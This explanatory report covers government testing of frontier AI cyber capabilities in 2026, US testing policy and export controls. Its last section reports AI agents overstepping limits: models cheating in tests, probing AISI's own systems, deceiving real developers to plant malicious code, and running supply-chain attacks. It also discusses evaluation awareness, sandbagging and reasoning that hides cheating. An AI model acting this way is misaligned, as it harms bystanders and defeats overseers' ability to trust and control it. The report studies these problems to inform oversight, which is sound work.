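AISI could not say how far above the trends Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were because its tasks had become too easy. To estimate where a model becomes unreliable, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

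The token limit makes old and new models comparable, but it lowers the newest models' scores most, because they make better use of extra tokens. In another post that summer, AISI reported that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to improve. The doubling times are therefore best read as the pace of progress on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed token limit. Some of the scores may also be too high, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

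### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections, to test whether a model can combine the many skills an attacker needs. Short exercises test these skills one at a time. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

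Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. But it failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves computers that control industrial equipment.

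Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

#### What ten attempts can show

It is tempting to conclude that the newer version was twice as good as the older one. Ten attempts are too few to show this. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate is

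(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Model | Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2 to 40% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 11 to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 11 to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 31 to 83% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 31 to 60%. If both had the same true success rate, their nine successes would be split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. The score on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better, though it may well have been, and its success on Cooling Tower supports that.

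Testers would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI put the cost of a full attempt by Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 42 attempts would cost only about $3,600. Newer models may cost more, and testers who have a model for only a few days before its release may not have time for that many attempts.

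The average number of steps is more informative than the number of complete successes because it also includes data from failed attempts. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differed by six steps on average, which is better evidence of a real gap than the difference between three complete successes and none.

#### What the simulation left out

The test network had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The network's designers had also built in a path that an attacker could follow to the end, which a real network may not have. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

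That is a fair reading, and many real organisations, perhaps including the hospital in the earlier example, are small and weakly defended. But a model whose activity is easy to detect could score well in this simulation and still be caught within minutes on a network with active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI has said that it will build simulations with monitoring and real-time responses.

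Some people thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. This suggests that Mythos Preview was not unique, but not that the ability was harmless, because a second company's model now had it. In June President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to models with strong cyber capabilities.

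By August, other models had caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had finished the simulation, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would have found it harder to use them this way.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

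The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can monitor users, close accounts and repair safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control over downloaded copies. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

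AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short exercises and matched it to the earlier closed model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released that February. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it.

V4-Pro did worse on the network simulations than AISI's headline figure suggests. It fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models even when new. CAISI had earlier put V4-Pro about eight months behind on average across five fields. AISI gave the simulations less weight because it has so few, but they are closer to a real attack than the short exercises are.

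The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Opus model. An attacker could therefore make up for some of the difference in skill by running more attempts. Safeguards had little effect. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

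AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of either open model, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It also cautioned that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

#### What the gap means for tests before release

If AISI finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased closed model, the company can strengthen its safeguards, limit who may use it or hold it back, but someone else could still publish an equally capable open-weight model a few months later. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, people could download a model as capable as the first Mythos Preview between about August and November 2026. Early testing still warns defenders and gives them some "preparation time", as AISI calls it, to repair their systems. But a government that tests only the leading closed models before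 release won't detect when the ability becomes available without safeguards.

Testing an open-weight model is most useful before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. This can leave testers little time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

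Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models in the tests. On average, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while the American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tests on flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best models did in about 20. Its average on The Last Ones was close to that of Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate of the gap. But it did finish the simulation once, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so outsiders can now run the model on their own machines.

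## June to August 2026: the second US executive order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and 16 months later he signed his own order on AI testing. The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. AISI found that it could also complete a simulated attack on a company network. Fortune (2026) reported that soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives.

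Even officials who disliked regulation had a reason to want early access to such a model, because they could use it to find and fix flaws in government systems before criminals or foreign states had anything similar.

### The draft that Trump withdrew

Officials considered several ways of getting that access. An early, unsigned draft would have made testing before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by the start of May, some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so five leading developers had agreed to government tests before Trump signed the order.

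The draft order that reached Trump later that month was voluntary for developers. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, would have designed a framework for them to work with the government on releases, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies would have had 90 days to test new models.

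Accounts differ on how long before release the draft order called for developers to hand over their models. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a draft that called for at least 90 days, while Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) described a period of up to 90 days. A developer that chose to follow the first version would have had to finish its model three months before release, whereas the second would have allowed it to hand the model over a week before.

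Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). He worried that the order might shrink America's lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks opposed the draft, and that OpenAI supported it. Kahn pointed out in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) that much of Trump's political movement favoured AI regulation.

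The industry was divided, though Axios found technology companies broadly supportive of testing. One practical worry was that a company sharing a model with the US government for 90 days might be unable to give it to allied countries for their own tests.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 12 days after calling off the ceremony. The clearest change was that the 90-day period was cut to 30 days.

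### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers testing. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret benchmark and a voluntary framework. He put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, had run the government's unclassified tests until then, but the department now has only a consulting role, through NIST.

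The agencies must develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. That phrase could mean only the choice of threshold, but commentators generally take it to include deciding which models exceed it.

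The framework must let a developer do these things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". This access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

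Suppose the company behind the hospital-hacking model asks in August whether its model qualifies and learns that it does. It could give the government access on 1 September, and on 1 October let a group of hospitals and software makers use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Section 3 sets no date for public release, so the company might release the model to the public in December or never.

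The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come long before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gives the government two days is still within the terms. This section of the order does not require a developer to wait for the results. Many reports described the 30 days as a period before public release, including Fortune on the day of the signing and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) two months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the period correctly.

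Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Sacks had secured this protection because he feared that licensing would let the biggest companies shape the rules in their favour, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). But the clause limits only the powers that section 3 creates. Section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

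### The orders of 2023 and 2026 compared

The six questions from the opening section show how far the two orders differ.

| Question | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Potential dual-use foundation models, at first those above a published limit on training compute | Models whose cyber abilities pass a secret threshold |
| Must developers take part? | They had to report, but did not have to test | No |
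| What access do testers get? | None to the model, only reports on training, security and red-team results | Access to the model, with no mention of removing safeguards or fine-tuning |
| When does it happen? | Continuing reports, with no deadline tied to release | Up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners |
| Who sees the results? | Federal officials, under a law that restricts publication | Federal officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
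| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |

Biden's 2023 order required developers to give the government information, but not access to their models. Trump's 2026 order asks for access, but developers can refuse. If a developer takes part, the 2026 order is much more useful to the government, because testers can examine the model itself instead of the developer's description of it. If the developer refuses, the government gets less than it would have under the 2023 order, which required the company to disclose its training plans.

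The compute threshold was also easier for developers to use, because they could calculate their training compute in advance. They can't know whether a model passes a secret test without asking. But a test of ability can catch a small, efficient model that a compute limit would miss.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers had helped to red-team Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

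On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

#### What the government had found

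The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor, already known flaws.

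Anthropic later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government had presented its evidence orally and published none of it, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

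#### The legal basis

Commerce relied on the export control regulations, which let it impose an immediate licence requirement on a company by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis "novel and uncertain". One of the rules in the letter concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but Lutnick's restriction covered foreigners from all countries.

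The government would have a harder time showing that a foreigner who types a question to Fable 5 receives an export. The regulations cover the release of technology, but a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce could argue that a rival might train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. The essay replies that someone can also work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

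Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case, especially for the weights, but doubted that it covered all remote use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the restriction, but Commerce lifted it a week later.

#### How the restriction ended

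Commerce let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

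Lutnick also set conditions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. He wrote in a post that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

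The word "approve" suggests licensing, which section 3 says the order does not authorize. Within a month of Trump's order, one developer had needed a licence, and OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

#### How voluntary the order is

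Compliance with the order is still legally voluntary. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models even though the company had taken part in testing, so the restriction was not a punishment for refusing a test. This suggests that cooperation does not protect a developer, and that a developer thinking of declining must consider how officials who can restrict its models might react. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warned that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if doing so leads to recalls.

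This is only one case, though, and an unusual one. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk before the company released Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how officials would treat a company they were on good terms with, but it gives some support to critics who feared the administration would use its discretion against opponents.

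Anthropic wanted Congress to create a power to block unsafe releases, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Lutnick's letter came closer than anything in the executive order to the approval power that the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted for British regulators, but it was not based on published standards.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed this without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House went through the framework with invited companies and told them it would not publish it.

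What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives these details:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are outside the framework, which states that it does not restrict them once they are public.
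- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

If these accounts are accurate, the framework's definition differs from the order's. It could cover biological as well as cyber risks, but it excludes open models, although section 3 does not. This is a large gap, because AISI had just found leading open-weight models only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

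Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This helps avoid the trouble testers had with an early version of o1 in 2024, but testing later leaves developers less time to fix what the testers find.

#### Which developers take part

There is no public list of participants. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August briefing, according to Forlini, but attending does not commit a company to submitting a model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

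OpenAI is the clearest case of participation. Altman said in September that the company had submitted its new model, Astra, for review, and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards and staff to help the testers. Google gave the government a cyber model before release in July, but officials had not yet finished the framework.

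Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say that a review took place, so a company could decline a review without the public knowing.

#### The dispute over secrecy

The order makes the benchmark secret but not the framework. Defenders of the decision not to publish the framework cited national security and said the document was likely to change. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted in The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. That distinction seems right, because publishing the questions could spoil the tests, but neither developers nor attackers would gain much from a published timetable or a list of reviewing agencies.

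Semafor's *View* defended the reviews differently, saying they are mainly meant to give the government a head start and were never likely to certify a model as safe. This fairly describes section 3, and a head start does not depend on public confidence. But Altman and Lutnick both spoke publicly about these reviews after releases, and customers can't tell what a completed review means without knowing the standards.

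Secrecy may also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in the industry feared companies that hadn't attended the briefing would stay away because they knew too little about the terms. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by September the administration faced a lawsuit over the framework. By then, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was also calling for the framework to be published.

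### Who decides, and what they test for

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outsider could tell. The Federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already work on secret projects and don't depend on developers for money.

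However, they depend on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They could still catch technical errors. The official consultations in section 3 are a weaker check, because the NSA director can ignore the advice. For now, the order's terms limit the harm from a wrong decision. A model wrongly placed above the threshold faces an optional review. The greater danger is a capable model that falls below it, since its developer then has no reason under the order to offer early access.

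The choice of trusted partners also gives some companies an advantage over their competitors. With a month's early access to a powerful hacking model, a bank can repair its systems first, and a security company can build better products. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Fortune that giving the government so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent" that could let it "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Under Section 3, the government and the developer choose partners jointly, and a developer that stays out of the framework can choose its own. But the dispute over Fable 5 gives developers a reason not to test how freely they can refuse the government. The Federation wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing partners based on what they do, which would at least let a rejected hospital or bank ask why.

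The order is also narrower than Biden's, which required companies to report the results of tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons or replicate themselves. Trump's threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at planning biological experiments might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service saw this as part of a wider shift from AI safety to security. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements with developers, but the 30-day period and the plan for trusted partners don't apply to those tests.

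### The worry about delay

Trump had withdrawn the May draft because he feared it would slow the industry, and some free-market critics thought the final version might slow it too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the unpublished framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

The order's text gives the objection little support, because the review is optional and can run while the developer finishes its own preparations. Export controls caused the longest known interruption, the 18 days without Fable 5. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed that interruption partly on the lack of a standard way to evaluate a model's risks and respond in proportion. If he is right, a published procedure might reduce delays, because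 officials who had a limited remedy would have less reason to shut a model down.

Delay can also reduce security. The trusted partners would use a new model to repair hospitals, banks and power grids, and they may have to wait if the government reviews it first. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI estimated in July, defenders have roughly 120 to 210 days before anyone can download a similar tool. A 30-day wait would use up about 14 to 25% of that time, and a 90-day wait about 40 to 75%. This is a better argument for the cut to 30 days than Trump's worry about the industry, but it applies only if the review postpones the partners' access.

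It also remained unclear whether allied governments could be trusted partners. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios reported that the British government had not responded to questions about this. Within weeks, the US government was asking developers to withhold models from AISI until American testers had seen them.

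## July to October 2026: when tested models break the rules

A model's score on a hacking test is only useful if the model got it the way the testers intended. On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that models regularly try to get round the rules of its cyber tests. Within days, agents in one of those tests were acting against real people on the internet.

### Cheating in cyber tests

The rules of these capture-the-flag tests limit which systems a model may attack and what it may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside those limits, or doing something the rules explicitly forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition depends on what the model does, so a model that misunderstands the rules can cheat without intending to deceive.

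Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five tried to in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

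GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports 475 runs for each of the other models too. With that many runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. AISI found no sign that more capable models cheat more. It thought that how developers train a model strongly affects how much it cheats, which would mean that developers can reduce cheating.

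Some models searched for answers online. Others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the solution. One model was working on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, and it used an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI wrote that it could have succeeded against weaker security.

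To find the cheating, AISI had another language model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, and checked it against cheating that people had found to estimate how much it missed. It may still have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable as long as false positives are now rare, since they would raise the rates.

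Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check. Their answers did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some answers described a forbidden action as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning was not much better as evidence. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of the cases where it cheated. Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. AISI could not check GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 this way because it lacked full access to their reasoning. The terms of access therefore affect both how high a score testers can get from a model and whether they can tell how it got that score.

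### How cheating changes a score

Suppose the hospital-hacking model attempts 100 exercises. It solves 40 properly, finds the answers to another 12 online and fails the remaining 48. If the testers don't notice that it looked up answers, they will report a score of 52%.

If the testers notice, they have to decide how to score the 12 exercises. Counting them as failures gives 40%, which may be too low, because the model might have solved some of them properly if it had not found the answers. Leaving them out gives 40 of 88, or 45%, but assumes the model would have done as well on those 12 as on the others. To find out, the testers would have to block the shortcut and run the 12 exercises again.

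An inflated score could lead officials to restrict a model that is less dangerous than it looks. But some cheating is evidence of skill, because a model that breaks into the testing software has shown some ability to break into software, even though it has not solved the exercise.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and to its knowledge none of the reported results includes a successful cheat. This makes it less likely that cheating inflated AISI's results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, although reviewers can remove only the cheating they recognise. The review also takes time, which testers often lack before a release. AISI noted that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

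### The incident of July 2026

On 25 July AISI started a routine exercise to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The testers gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 actions on the live internet, across 10 runs, that went beyond what the testers had intended to allow.

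Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models stayed within their limits in all 44 of their runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and account details online, which later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

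In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities, used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and sent deceptive messages directly to real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two developers unconnected to the test for legitimate targets.

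The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases people's alertness had narrowly prevented harm, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

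None of the agents broke out of its sandbox, and none needed to, because the testers had already connected them to the internet. AISI gave several reasons for what happened:

- The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.
- AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for certain purposes. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions did say which networks the agents could attack, and named some systems they could not.
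- Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The security team noticed the data transfers through its general monitoring, three days after the activity began.
- AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough.

Developers had similar accidents that summer. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's agents had taken test answers from the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and that Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three organisations from misconfigured test environments.

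### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before it resumed them:

1. **Internet access.** Testers have to justify giving a model internet access each time, instead of allowing it by default, and the simulated networks get finer controls on what an agent can reach. AISI already had such controls in its other evaluations.
2. **Monitoring.** New tools watch each test while it runs and can flag or block an action outside its scope.
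3. **Test design.** Testers assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. It described this as the first phase of the work. The riskiest tests had been on hold for about two months.

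The changes deal directly with the causes AISI had identified. The check on intended solutions is especially useful, because a faulty task contributed to both the attack on AISI's own systems and some of the July runs. But it won't catch every mistake. AISI ran its hardest network simulation without internet access, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error again gave the models more access than the testers had intended, this time inside the simulation.

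### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was released to the public, AISI also tested whether it would behave like the agents in the July incident. AISI ran the test in a simulation with imitation internet targets, so the model could not reach any live system. The testers again switched off the cyber classifiers.

The test was about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack anyway:

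| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain the attacks.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused. The 29.2% figure is therefore most relevant to agents that work for long periods without anyone answering their questions, and it may overstate the risk where a person has to approve each serious step.

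OpenAI reported the opposite trend from its own tests. In realistic browsing and office settings, it found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. Both results can be true, because a model can behave better with office software but worse when it has a hacking task and its filters are off. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block attacks like those in AISI's simulation, but AISI thought sandboxing and monitoring might also be necessary.

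AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of these results, because Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and acted differently.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers call this more general problem evaluation awareness. It can make a model look safer than it is, which is the opposite of the error that cheating can cause. The model may follow the rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. AISI looked for sandbagging in 2025.

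If an agent recognises some of its tests, the results can understate how often it breaks the rules in real use. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and always follows the rules in those, but breaks them at a rate b in the other tests and in real use. Testers will then observe a rate of (1 − r) × b. If they observe 2%, and the agent recognised three-quarters of the tests, its rate in real use is 2% ÷ 0.25, or 8%. Testers don't know r, however, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

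In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can work out where it is, but it doesn't show that knowing this changes how an agent behaves.

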